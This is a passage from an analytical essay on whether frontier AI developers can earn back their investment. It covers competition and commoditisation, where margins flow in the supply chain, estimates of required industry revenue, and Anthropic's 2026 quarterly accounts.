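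Specialisation could protect several developers from competition at once. Sevilla and colleagues see early signs of it in Anthropic's focus on programming, Google DeepMind's on science and Meta's on AI companions. tmychow compares it with proprietary trading, in which firms invest their own money. Several trading firms can prosper because each has secret methods that work in particular markets, which they protect with lawsuits and employment contracts that can keep staff from joining a rival for three years. tmychow doubts that AI developers can do the same, because more computing has tended to improve a model at everything. California also does not enforce such contracts, and ideas spread quickly among its technology companies. Amodei also says that rivals soon rediscover simple ideas, but he thinks the collective know-how needed to build something complicated is harder to copy.

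Even if rivals do catch up, several developers could recover their costs from the kind of temporary lead that Aghion and Howitt described. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $300 million a month above its running costs while it is the best available, then nothing once a rival matches it. It would recover its development cost if it stayed ahead for three and a third months. If three developers each released one such model a year and led for four months, each could make $200 million a year, even though competition had eliminated the profit on every older model.

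This arrangement is fragile. If rivals need only three months to catch up, each model loses $100 million. If the next model costs $3 billion and earns $600 million a month, it must stay ahead for five months to recover its cost. A developer also loses its entire investment if its model is never the best, and no developer is guaranteed a period in the lead.

The blogger Nicolas (2026) argues in *The moat is moot* that developers can stay ahead by releasing new models, even though they can't stop competitors from catching up with each one. Anthropic and OpenAI typically release a new model every eight weeks, while the best open-weight models take about four months to catch up with the best closed ones. But Anthropic and OpenAI also have to stay ahead of each other, and the gap between them may be much shorter than four months. Frequent releases are also expensive, unless much of the research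 behind one model carries over to the next.

### Profitable models and a loss-making company

Frontier developers have mostly lost money so far, but Amodei argues that a company can lose money every year even if each of its models is profitable. In his example on Cheeky Pint, each of three generations of models costs ten times as much to train as the last and brings in twice its training cost the following year. For simplicity, the example leaves out the cost of running the models.

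| Year | Revenue from the previous year's model | Spending on the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | $0.1 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

The first model makes a profit of $100 million and the second makes $1 billion. The company's losses still grow, because each year it earns revenue from a small model while paying for a much larger one. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer* reports that Amodei used the same example to explain why Anthropic was deliberately unprofitable.

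He returned to the subject on the Dwarkesh Podcast and included running costs. In his example, a model that cost $1 billion to train brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it earns a $2 billion profit. But the company spends $10 billion on the next model in the same year, so it loses $7 billion overall.

The company makes a profit in a given year if its current model earns more, after running costs, than the next model costs to train. If models earn back twice their training cost, as in the table, the company breaks even when training costs double each year and makes a profit when they grow more slowly. Amodei expects that growth to slow eventually. Computing has been growing about threefold a year, and he does not think the economy will grow by more than 10–20% a year even with advanced AI.

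The example assumes that every model earns back twice its cost, but Dubach, in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, questions whether customers will keep paying enough for each improvement. The last model matters most because it costs far more than the others. Training all three models in the table costs $11.1 billion, and the first two bring in $2.2 billion, so the third must bring in at least $8.9 billion for the company to break even. If it brings in only $5 billion, the company loses $3.9 billion overall, even though the first two models were profitable.

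Dubach also points out that an open-weight model of similar quality could arrive within months and shorten the period in which customers pay a premium. Amodei plays down the difference between open and closed rivals, since whoever pays to run an open model will want a margin. But a company that runs a model it got for free has no training cost to recover, so it can make money at a price that would leave the model's developer with a loss.

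Sevilla and colleagues estimate that GPT-5, the best-documented case, earned back only about 40% of its development cost, which does not fit Amodei's claim that individual models are profitable. They warn that chief executives can be expected to present their companies' finances favourably. Still, they consider it "very possible" that AI companies will become profitable, partly because later models may stay competitive for longer than GPT-5 did.

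### When does the spending slow down?

Amodei described two ways the growth in training costs could end. Models might become too expensive for anyone to build a larger one, and the company that trained the last one would become "a large, very profitable business". Or models might stop improving, and developers would have to write off one very expensive, disappointing model before returning to their earlier size.

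Dwarkesh Patel doubted that profits would follow in either case. He argued that a developer can charge a premium only because its model is better than the alternatives, so its profits depend on progress never stopping. *Unit economics vs the singularity* similarly argues that if progress slows, developers may have to compete on price, because customers can easily switch and rivals can use distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a better one's answers. Developers could then lose the leads they charge for just as training costs stop growing.

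Amodei replied that profits would not depend on endless progress, because there would still be only a few companies with different models. That is plausible only if entry stays expensive. In the Cournot example, if slower progress cut the fixed cost of a competitive model from 400 to 100, nine firms could break even and the price would fall from 60 to 50. Each firm would earn a normal return on its new spending but have nothing left to cover losses from the boom.

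No developer can safely stop training alone, because its customers would leave for a rival's newer model. *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* calls this a problem for individual companies but not for the industry. If nobody could pay for the next generation, every developer would keep selling its current models, and slower progress would give later models time to earn back their costs. But developers are unlikely to all run out of money at once. Google can pay for another generation from its advertising profits after developers that depend on outside investors have had to stop.

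Amodei himself said his argument could fail if AI models learn to build other AI models and that ability spreads, because expertise and capital would then no longer keep newcomers out. He expected this to happen, if at all, well after AI had become far more capable, and thought it would remove barriers to entry throughout the economy. Yet Anthropic's plans depend on part of the same process. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the prospectus for its share sale describes using AI to improve AI as the core of its business plan and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. This process could increase the lead of a few companies if only they can do it, but it could also remove the high cost of entry that protects them if the ability spreads.

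## The case that models become commodities and the profit goes elsewhere

In May 2023 an internal Google memo titled "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI" leaked. A moat, in business jargon, is anything that keeps rivals from taking a company's customers. Meta had shared its LLaMA model only with researchers, but the trained parameters had recently appeared on the internet, and volunteers had quickly adapted the model to follow instructions and run on a laptop. Luke Sernau, the engineer who wrote the memo, said they were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. He doubted that customers would pay for a restricted product when a free one was about as good.

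Narayanan and Kapur call the memo the first prominent argument they know of that developers have no moat. Paid models are still some months ahead of free ones, so Sernau was wrong, or at least early, to say that free models would overtake them. But the argument holds even if they never do, as long as there are enough good models that no seller can charge much more than the others.

In late 2024 Paterson argued in *Building LLMs is probably not going be a brilliant business* that a technology can succeed while the companies that build it earn very little. He compared developers to airlines, which transformed travel but kept going bankrupt. Airlines buy from two powerful aircraft makers and sell to passengers who will switch to save a little money. Paterson thought developers were worse off because they had only one real supplier, Nvidia. That part is out of date, since Google designs its own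 AI chips and Anthropic buys some of Amazon's.

### Why useful models might earn little

Narayanan and Kapur, writing in July 2026, expect AI to become an essential part of most knowledge work and to be as transformative as the industrial revolution. But they think developers will struggle to profit from inference, because the value a product creates does not determine its price when buyers have a close substitute.

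Suppose a model saves a law firm $1 million a year and costs its developer $20,000 to run. A sole seller could charge almost $1 million. If a second developer offers an equally good model, the two can undercut each other until the firm pays about $20,000 and keeps the other $980,000. If both models improve and save the firm $2 million, the price stays at about $20,000.

Narayanan and Kapur expect such a price war mainly because developers have similar models and similar costs, and customers can switch easily. They contrast AI developers, which publish scores on the same tests, with Apple, which avoids competing on measurable features such as processor speed and sells a brand and a promise that its products just work. They also expect costs to become more alike once the frontier moves more slowly, because inference will then make up most of the cost, and it varies even less between developers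 than training does.

This forecast is about a settled market, so they give little weight to three facts that dominate the current debate:

- Token prices are falling, which critics take as a sign of a shrinking business. But if the price halves and customers use three times as much, spending rises by half.
- Computing is scarce, which optimists take as a sign of pricing power. Narayanan and Kapur expect new data centres and more efficient software to end the shortage.
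- Many subscriptions sell below cost, and critics predict that customers will leave when prices rise. Narayanan and Kapur think customers could be willing to pay enormous sums, but that competition will decide how much they actually pay.

They also calculate that developers could not make up for thin margins through volume alone.

Recent margins have been high. Qiu's *The Year the Commodity Layer Ate the Stack* cites SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from 38% at the end of 2025 to more than 70% by mid-2026, while its annualised revenue grew from about $9 billion to more than $44 billion. On those estimates, customers went from paying 1.6 times what it costs to serve them to paying more than 3.3 times that cost. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* takes its higher figure of 85% from the company's prospectus. That margin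 must leave out most of Anthropic's costs, because the company made an operating loss in the third quarter.

These figures suggest there is no price war today, but a shortage of computing power may be keeping them high. SemiAnalysis expects that to continue. If computing power becomes plentiful and tokens still sell for three times their running cost, the commodity argument will have proved wrong.

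A developer with monopoly-like control of the market could escape the price war, but Narayanan and Kapur consider this unlikely because three companies have stayed at the frontier. The exception would be a developer whose AI improved itself so quickly that nobody could catch up. They call this highly implausible and leave the detailed argument to a forthcoming paper. They add that investors and policymakers need a plan for a world in which it doesn't happen. Their essay treats this point too briefly, given that Anthropic's prospectus, as Mowshowitz reads it, puts AI that improves AI at the centre of its business plan. But if several developers build such AI at around the same time, progress could speed up without any of them gaining a decisive lead.

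### Intelligence sold like electricity

In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) compares AI models to the electricity supply. Early electric companies made much economic activity possible but earned only a regulated margin on delivering power. Grogan expects models to become as interchangeable as electricity. The profit would then go to whoever has proprietary data, experience of fitting AI into important work, security clearances or a record of reliability.

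Grogan relies heavily on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025 that matched OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of under $6 million. Goldstein and Salib mention the objection that DeepSeek's published costs leave out the research that made such cheap training possible, but they think this changes little because others can now copy the method. In March 2026 Grogan declared that the era of the foundation model was over, but Anthropic's margins rose sharply in the same half-year. His comparison with electricity is also imperfect, because regulators limited what electric companies could charge, while he expects competition from open models to limit AI prices.

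*The Graded Kilobyte* (2026) uses the same comparison to describe a possible market in inference. Before buyers can trade something as a commodity, they need a way to certify its quality and measure its quantity. A bank could then order a quantity of answers of a certain grade for delivery next March without caring which developer supplied them. Inference would have a spot price for immediate use and forward contracts for later use, as electricity does. The paper predicts that intelligence will soon become as ordinary a commodity as electricity.

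Even in such a market, some developers could make money. If a given grade sells for $10 and costs one developer $6 to supply but the others $9, the efficient developer earns $4 per unit. *The Graded Kilobyte* therefore predicts that developers will profit from making models cheaper to run. How long that profit lasts depends on how quickly rivals copy the improvement, and Narayanan and Kapur think they copy quickly. The forecast also assumes that models will keep different strengths, weaknesses and prices, because otherwise grading them and choosing between them would have little value.

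### Where the lost margin would go

If developers lost their margin on inference, somebody else would gain it. Tunguz estimates that the company running the model keeps 24 cents of each dollar the customer spends, before any cost of developing the model. The table shows three simple possibilities, in cents, for where that money would go if competition reduced the company's margin to nothing.

| Who gains the 24 cents | Customer pays | Application keeps | Model company keeps | Cloud company receives |
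|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 100 | 40 | 24 | 36 |
| Application company | 100 | 64 | 0 | 36 |
| Customer | 76 | 40 | 0 | 36 |
| Cloud company and its suppliers | 100 | 40 | 0 | 60 |

The money goes to the suppliers of computing if it is scarce, and to the application company if customers have no good alternative to its product. If both markets are competitive, customers get it.

Chip designers currently have the strongest claim to the profit. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia made an operating profit of $77.5 billion, or 67 cents per dollar of revenue. Its gross margin was almost 75%, and its operating expenses, which include research, were only 8 cents per dollar. In 2025, OpenAI spent more on research and development alone than it took in as revenue.

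Nvidia's margin may have stopped growing, though. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), the company expects revenue of about $130 billion next quarter but a lower gross margin of 71–72%. Adjusted for that quarter's extra week, gross profit per week would stay about the same, at roughly $6.6–6.7 billion, even though Nvidia would sell more. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, notes that Nvidia increasingly sells complete systems, whose memory, networking and other parts have different cost structures.

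Nvidia is also exposed if AI developers turn out to be unprofitable. During the quarter, its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, more than 13 times the cost of producing the goods it sold in that period. More than half of its data-centre revenue came from hyperscalers, some of which design their own chips.

The scarcest part of the AI supply chain may be chip manufacturing. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* cites a SemiAnalysis analysis of N3, one of TSMC's most advanced manufacturing processes, in which AI chips used 9% of output in 2025 and could use 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027. If TSMC cannot expand fast enough, it could charge more and take some of the profit that Nvidia now makes. The economists Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo expect profits to go to this end of the chain and to the companies that put AI to work in particular businesses,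 with little left for the model developers in between.

The argument that the profit will go to the hyperscalers rests more on customers' reluctance to switch clouds than on current AI profits. A customer can replace the model behind an application in an afternoon, but switching clouds takes much longer. Grogan points out that copying a company's data from one cloud to another is slow and expensive, that customers build their storage and security systems around a cloud over many years, and that cloud companies hold government authorisations that took years to get.

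*From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a paper on data centres and the power grid, puts hyperscalers' gross margins at 60–90%. But hyperscalers also sell older cloud services, software and advertising, so the figure doesn't show how profitable it is to rent out AI chips. CoreWeave's net loss suggests that renting them out is less profitable than those margins imply.

Hyperscalers also own shares in the developers they supply. Grogan reports that Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic and by February 2026 valued its stake at $60.6 billion. Anthropic also pays Amazon for chips and computing. Grogan sees this as a way for hyperscalers to profit from both their shares and their sales to developers. But if he is right that models will be worth little, Amazon stands to lose much of the value of its stake and perhaps some of the revenue from a very large customer.

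Application companies would have cheaper models to build on, but so would their competitors. Narayanan and Kapur say business software has sustained gross margins of 75% or more for decades. Tunguz assumes 40% for an AI application. An application company could close most of that gap if inference became cheaper and it kept its prices the same. To hold those prices, it would need something that a competitor with the same model couldn't offer, such as the thirty years of patient records that Grogan imagines a healthcare system owning.

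Customers could try to avoid paying a supplier's profit margin by running an open-weight model on their own computers. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) cautions that this is not necessarily cheaper. Suppose a server costs $100 a day and can produce 100 million tokens a day. A million tokens cost $1 if the server is always busy, but $10 if it is busy only a tenth of the time. A company with irregular demand may therefore do better by buying from competing suppliers, unless it has other reasons to keep its data in-house.

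### Huge sales and a 1% margin

Goldstein and Salib describe a future in which customers and the wider economy get almost all the benefits of AI. They suppose that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, and world output grows from about $110 trillion today to $672 trillion by 2045. In this scenario, four leading AI companies have automated about 6% of the economy. Each has revenue of $10 trillion a year, about 15 times Walmart's or Amazon's today, but fierce competition holds profit margins to around 1%, like those of American grocery stores.

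Each company would then make $100 billion a year. Only the most successful technology companies make that much today, but it would be a smaller share of world output than Google's profit is now. Goldstein and Salib conclude that investors would have earned poor returns while society gained enormously. They present this as a plausible scenario rather than a forecast, and warn that a company elsewhere in the supply chain could take the gains if it had enough market power.

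A grocer's 1% is what remains after all its costs, including the shops, whereas Goldstein and Salib say AI prices would cover little more than the marginal cost of running the models. If prices were only 1% above running costs, the $100 billion would have to pay for developing the next model before any of it counted as profit. With a gross margin of 2%, a company could spend $100 billion on development and keep the other $100 billion. Development would then cost one cent per dollar of revenue, compared with more than a dollar at OpenAI in 2025.

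Goldstein and Salib think development will cost little relative to the size of the market, so the scenario fits their wider argument. It shows that developers with very thin margins could recover their costs if sales grew far faster than spending on development. Whether they would also make a normal return depends on how much they had invested. If investors require 10% a year, a profit of $100 billion is enough for $1 trillion of investment. A developer that owned the data centres behind $10 trillion of sales would almost certainly have invested more than that.

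### Products that are hard to leave

Narayanan and Kapur expect developers to respond to such margins by moving "up the stack", from selling tokens to selling products and services that use them. IBM did something similar when computer hardware became a commodity, turning to services and eventually selling its personal computer business to Lenovo. Telephone companies tried hard to do the same but failed, and the profit went to the internet companies that used their networks.

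The move has already begun with products such as ChatGPT and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Developers are also connecting AI to companies' business records and sending engineers to redesign how customers work. The most ambitious product is the "digital worker", an AI agent that does a job within a team without waiting for someone to open a tool. Narayanan and Kapur suggest that Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, may be the first from a major AI company. Sellers of digital workers can compete for all of companies' spending on labour, which is far larger than their technology budgets.

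A digital worker would also be very hard to replace. After a year, it might hold a team's documents and past decisions, along with a lot of unwritten knowledge. A rival's model could be just as intelligent but have none of this knowledge. Unless the customer can take it to another provider, Narayanan and Kapur write, the customer has an employee that "effectively cannot be fired".

People can become attached to a product too. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o, users protested until the company brought it back. Staff may learn how one system behaves and lose the ability to work without it. Customers who can't easily judge the quality of the work, as with much legal or strategic advice, may stay with a supplier they trust even if another is cheaper.

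Other ways of keeping customers look weaker. OpenAI's store for custom versions of ChatGPT did not become a marketplace that kept users from leaving. Long contracts and prepaid credits can delay customers from leaving, but experienced buyers will insist on being able to leave. Developers would like to charge for results, such as resolving a customer complaint, but they can't yet measure those results well. A fee per complaint would also encourage the seller to close cases without solving them and the buyer to combine several complaints into one.

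Developers may not win this business. Much of the information that would make an AI system hard to replace is already stored in software from companies such as Salesforce and SAP. Microsoft and Google can add AI to products that customers already pay for, which makes the AI seem free. Silicon Continent argues that developers will also struggle to benefit from what AI learns on the job in industries where customers keep full control of their data, such as machine tool manufacturing.

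Selling products does not guarantee a profit either. OpenAI has long earned most of its revenue from ChatGPT rather than from selling tokens, yet it spent about $2.60 for every dollar it took in during 2025. Narayanan and Kapur focus on business customers, whom they expect to provide most of the industry's revenue. A consumer chatbot with mostly free users may be a poor guide to that market.

### Market power in another layer

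If developers earn back their investment because customers find it hard to leave their products, they are relying on market power. Suppose a digital worker costs its developer $20,000 a year to run, and a rival offers an equally good one at that price. Switching would cost the customer $60,000 in lost knowledge and retraining. A customer planning three years ahead will therefore stay at any price up to $40,000 a year. The developer can charge twice its marginal cost even though the underlying models are interchangeable.

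Making this argument means accepting much of the weak form of the monopoly claim, that sellers need enough market power to keep prices above marginal cost. Narayanan and Kapur come close to saying so when they conclude from their survey of earlier industries that businesses with heavy investment can sustain high margins only by becoming like software, with its switching costs, or by reaching a concentrated market. They reject the strong form, since several companies could each have customers who find it hard to leave. They therefore disagree with Amodei mostly about whether the model itself or the product around it protects a company from competition.

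Switching costs alone may not be enough for a developer to recover its costs. Every developer can see that a new customer will later bring in $60,000 more over three years than it costs to serve. If their products are identical, developers will compete for that customer with discounts at signing until they have given away the whole $60,000, leaving nothing to pay for the model. A developer therefore also needs a better or different product, or an existing relationship that gives it an advantage when the customer first chooses.

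Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, use a two-period mathematical model to find a similar reason for low initial prices. A company builds an application on one developer's AI model and gradually learns how to get good results from it. In the second period, a rival developer arrives. If the company learns a lot that applies only to the first AI model, the first developer does best by charging a low fee at the start, because that experience will make the company less likely to leave later. If the experience carries over to other AI models, the developer finds it harder to keep the customer. The result also suggests that switching may be harder than Narayanan and Kapur assume, although the paper does not measure how hard it is in practice.

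Kshirsagar and Chen (2026), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, worry that groups of established companies are already using low prices in this way. They argue that these groups can win business customers now and keep them even if models become commodities and better alternatives appear. By groups, Kshirsagar means partnerships between hyperscalers and developers, such as Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. The hyperscalers could then end up with much of the profit from products built on the developers' models.

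An OECD policy brief finds that the market for AI models has been dynamic over the past three years but that structural risks to competition persist elsewhere in the supply chain. Narayanan and Kapur say competition authorities have mostly examined the lower layers of that chain, and they want rules on portability before customers become dependent on a few products. Such rules would let a company take its digital worker's accumulated knowledge to a competing developer. They would also weaken the protection that Narayanan and Kapur expect developers to rely on to earn back their investment.

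## How much must be earned back, and what the accounts show

How much market power AI companies need depends on how much they have to earn. Published estimates range from about $2 trillion to about $32 trillion of revenue a year. Several competitors might share $2 trillion, but even a monopoly probably couldn't earn $32 trillion. The estimates differ mostly because analysts count different investments, expect equipment to last for different periods and deduct different costs.

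### What the hyperscalers would have to earn

Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time*, estimate that six companies building data centres for AI (Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX) have spent about $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024 and taken in $277 billion of revenue from it. The companies would need $2.4 trillion of AI revenue over the next six years to break even on that spending, and $3.8 trillion to earn as much on it as they do on their existing businesses.

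The companies plan to keep building, and Bernstein and Cummings expect them to spend $5.7 trillion from 2026 to 2030. By the same method, that spending would require $13.1–18.7 trillion of revenue over ten years. Just to break even, the six companies would need about as much new revenue from AI as their total revenue over the past ten years.

Their method takes the spending as given and calculates how much revenue would repay it, giving less weight to later revenue. At a cost of capital of 10%, a dollar that arrives in five years is worth 62 cents today, and one in ten years is worth 39 cents. "Breaking even" in this sense includes a normal return. The higher estimates require more than a normal return, because these companies' existing businesses are unusually profitable. A company can recover its costs without earning these higher returns, though investors may well hope for them.

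Bernstein and Cummings think AI is in a financial bubble, mainly because of timing. Technology companies expect AI chips to earn money for only five or six years, whereas customers can take decades to reorganise their work around a new technology. In 1900, electricity supplied 5% of mechanical power, and it took another 30 years to reach 80%. Cummings expects somebody to make trillions of dollars in profit from AI eventually, but too late to justify the current investment.

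Other analysts have reached similar totals. *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) describes a comparison by Callum Williams of *The Economist*, who concluded in his own July 2026 analysis that AI revenues were growing fast, but not fast enough. The estimates he compared call for $2.4–3.0 trillion of additional AI revenue a year by 2030, five to six times the current level. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears because the analysts, though they worked independently, probably relied on many of the same spending plans.

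They may also disagree about how much AI revenue there is now. The figure of five to six times the current level implies that companies now take in about $500 billion a year. Bernstein and Cummings's own estimate for the six hyperscalers implies less than $200 billion. Some of the difference may come from including more companies, and some from counting the same money more than once.

The consulting firm Bain has a higher estimate, that AI will need $6 trillion of yearly revenue by 2031, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI spending is racing toward $1.5T a year*. That is a demanding ratio of four dollars of revenue for each dollar of yearly investment. In *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI's $6 Trillion Buildout*, Quinn (2026) argues for Bain that higher productivity alone won't supply this revenue, and that AI would also have to create new sources of growth.

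### Paying for the equipment twice

Narayanan and Kapur's figure is far larger. They calculate it in response to the suggestion that developers could make up for thin margins by selling more. They spread an investment of $4–8 trillion over five years, which gives $0.8–1.6 trillion a year, and assume that AI companies keep 5% of their revenue as net profit. To earn back the investment, the companies would then need revenue of $16–32 trillion a year. Narayanan and Kapur note that the upper figure is about a quarter of world output.

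This calculation counts the cost of the equipment twice. Accountants spread the price of equipment over the years it lasts and deduct each year's share, called depreciation, before they arrive at net profit. If $4 trillion of equipment lasts five years, depreciation is $0.8 trillion a year. An industry with no net profit would still recover its $4 trillion over those five years. With $0.8 trillion of annual net profit as well, it would take in $1.6 trillion a year for its investors, or $8 trillion over the five years, a return of about 29% a year.

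Narayanan and Kapur could reply that the companies will have to spend the depreciation money on new equipment, which leaves only the net profit for investors. But then investors would get their $4 trillion back in five years and still own working data centres. At a cost of capital of 10%, they would need only half that profit, and revenue of $8 trillion would be enough.

A simpler approach is to treat the investment like a mortgage, with equal payments that cover both the amount borrowed and the return on whatever is still owed. For an investment I that lasts T years, with a cost of capital r, the yearly payment is

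I × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−T)

Earning back $4 trillion over five years at a 10% return takes about $1.06 trillion a year. In the first year, $0.4 trillion of that is the investors' return and $0.66 trillion repays part of the investment. By the end of the fifth year, the companies have repaid the full investment and investors have earned exactly their cost of capital.

Revenue must also cover other costs, including electricity, staff, research and marketing. If these take half of revenue, the industry needs about $2.1 trillion a year in revenue. If they take 80%, it needs about $5.3 trillion. The table shows the revenue needed, in trillions of dollars a year, when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

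| Assumption | Payment for the investment | Revenue if other costs take half | Revenue if other costs take 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 trillion, five years, 10% | 1.06 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| $8 trillion invested | 2.11 | 4.2 | 10.6 |
| Equipment lasts three years | 1.61 | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| Equipment lasts ten years | 0.65 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Investors require 15% | 1.19 | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| Investors require no return | 0.80 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
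| Income starts a year late | 1.16 | 2.3 | 5.8 |

The share taken by other costs matters most here and is the hardest to know. The cost of capital matters much less, because the investment is so short-lived that most of each payment goes toward replacing it.

Part of Narayanan and Kapur's argument still holds after the correction. Over the five years, investors need an average net profit of about $0.26 trillion a year on top of depreciation. At a net margin of 5%, that requires annual revenue of $5.1 trillion, or $10.2 trillion if the investment is $8 trillion. These figures are about a third of Narayanan and Kapur's, but they still equal about 4–8% of today's world output. At a net margin of 12%, as in the case where other costs take half of revenue, the required revenue falls from $5.1 trillion to $2.1 trillion.

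### How long do the chips last?

AI companies need much more revenue if their equipment has a shorter life. Bain estimated in September 2025 that by 2030 they would fall $800 billion a year short of the revenue they need. Kshirsagar and Chen argue that chips last only one to three years, because they fail or better ones replace them, while companies assume five or six in their accounts. With the shorter lifespan, Bain's estimated shortfall grows to more than $1.5 trillion a year.

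Fears about chip obsolescence may be too pessimistic. An older chip can still answer requests, and it is worth renting out as long as the rent exceeds its running costs. Computing is scarce enough that rents have recently risen, which extends the useful life of older chips. If supply catches up with demand, these chips could lose their value early.

Chips and other equipment make up about 80% of the cost of a data centre, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. If the remaining 20% pays for buildings and power connections that last 20 years, the yearly payment on $4 trillion is $0.94 trillion, only a little less than the $1.06 trillion it would be if all the money went on chips.

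### The same dollar at two companies

Comparing these requirements with the industry's current revenue can count the same dollar twice. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing and infrastructure, much of it bought from hyperscalers. If a customer pays Anthropic $100, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and its suppliers record up to $58. The combined revenue is up to $158, although the customer paid only $100.

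The revenue that companies need can also be counted twice. At CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, depreciation and operating profit together made up about 58% of revenue. If every cloud company had those proportions and every developer spent as much of its revenue on computing as Anthropic, about a third of each customer's dollar would be left to repay the investment in data centres. Cloud companies would need about $1.8 trillion of rent a year to cover the $1.06 trillion payment, and customers would have to pay developers about $3.2 trillion. Developers would pay the rent out of that $3.2 trillion, so adding the two figures to get $5 trillion would count the rent twice.

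This calculation is rough because CoreWeave made a net loss and other developers may spend differently from Anthropic. But it suggests that other costs amount to about two-thirds of what customers pay, so the required revenue would be slightly above the $2.4–3.0 trillion in Williams's comparison.

Double counting could make hyperscalers' AI revenue overstate demand. TBR's *AI & GenAI Market Landscape* finds that a disproportionate share of this revenue comes from model developers, which still pay some of their bills with investors' money. Bernstein and Cummings say their estimates of required revenue would rise further if they excluded payments between companies that own stakes in one another.

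Catalyst's *Follow the Money* counts only what final customers pay, excluding the money that application companies pass on to developers. It lists revenue at a yearly rate of $47 billion for Anthropic in May 2026, $25 billion for OpenAI in February and an estimated $15 billion for Google's Gemini. These total $87 billion, or about 4% of even the $2.1 trillion requirement, though all three have probably grown since.

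Sales through large cloud companies' online marketplaces make the revenue figures even harder to interpret. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, say that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which offer its models to their own cloud customers. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, point out that Anthropic records these sales gross, which means it counts the customer's whole payment as revenue even though the cloud company keeps part of it. A developer that recorded only its own share would report less revenue for the same sales.

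### Anthropic's three quarters

Anthropic's IPO filings offer the best view so far of what a frontier developer earns. The 2026 results, unlike the annual accounts, are unaudited. The table, in billions of dollars, combines figures reported by Rijo, Tully and the research firm Sacra. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
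|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Other operating costs | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |

These costs include training new models as well as serving customers. In early 2025, Anthropic earned only about 40 cents for each dollar it spent on computing (Lorica 2026, *Anthropic's IPO*). By the second quarter of 2026, it was earning more than twice what it spent on computing and made its first operating profit, of $974 million.

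Anthropic ended the third quarter with an operating loss of $567 million. Revenue grew by 47%, but the cost of computing grew by 77%. The company mainly blames $5.0 billion of computing that it rented at short notice. If that capacity had cost 25% less, Anthropic would have made an operating profit.

Another $2.0 billion of the third quarter's costs came from a programme in which Anthropic matches its employees' charitable donations with its own shares. Without that charge, its operating margin would have been about 8%, the same as in the second quarter. Anthropic also publishes an adjusted margin that leaves out both the donations and the shares it gives employees as pay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that this adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%. The adjusted figure is useful for judging how much cash the business needs, but it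 overstates the company's profit. Employees would presumably want more cash without the shares, and issuing new shares dilutes existing shareholders.

Anthropic's net loss was far larger than its operating loss. The net loss was $23.3 billion in the third quarter and $104.0 billion over nine months. Strauss and O'Reilly trace $94.3 billion of the nine-month loss to convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares, and to similar contracts.

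Suppose an investor lends a company $100 in return for a note that will convert into 10 shares, now worth $10 each. If the shares rise to $30, the company owes the investor shares worth $300. Accounting rules treat the extra $200 as a loss, though the company pays no cash. The company records this loss because it has become more valuable, and would have recorded a gain if its shares had fallen. Existing shareholders do bear a cost, since the investor gets $300 of shares for $100. But the loss is unrelated to whether customers pay enough to cover the cost of AI.

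Sacra reports that Anthropic's operations generated a net $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, after using a net $2 billion a year earlier. The company also earned $2.4 billion of interest on its cash and investments, which more than covered its operating loss of $1.3 billion. Mowshowitz therefore calls Anthropic profitable. That is fair if he means that it can cover its expenses, but it earned the interest on investors' money. Selling AI has roughly covered Anthropic's costs this year, including research, but has not yet produced a normal return.

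### What the 85% margin measures

*SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, a Chinese-language article by 许, covers a discussion of the prospectus by analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis. They describe the 85% margin that Palazzolo took from the prospectus as Anthropic's gross margin on inference, before the company pays for training, salaries or marketing. This helps to explain how the figure fits with an operating margin near zero.

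The analysts also mention a "compute margin" of 41%. This lower margin presumably deducts the computing used for training and research too, since Anthropic had 42% of its revenue left in the third quarter after paying for all its computing. If the inference margin was 85% in the second quarter, Anthropic spent about $1.7 billion on answering customers' requests and the other $3.8 billion or so of its computing bill on training, research and other uses. A company that sells its product for almost seven times what it costs to supply can still make almost no profit if it spends the difference on developing the next product.

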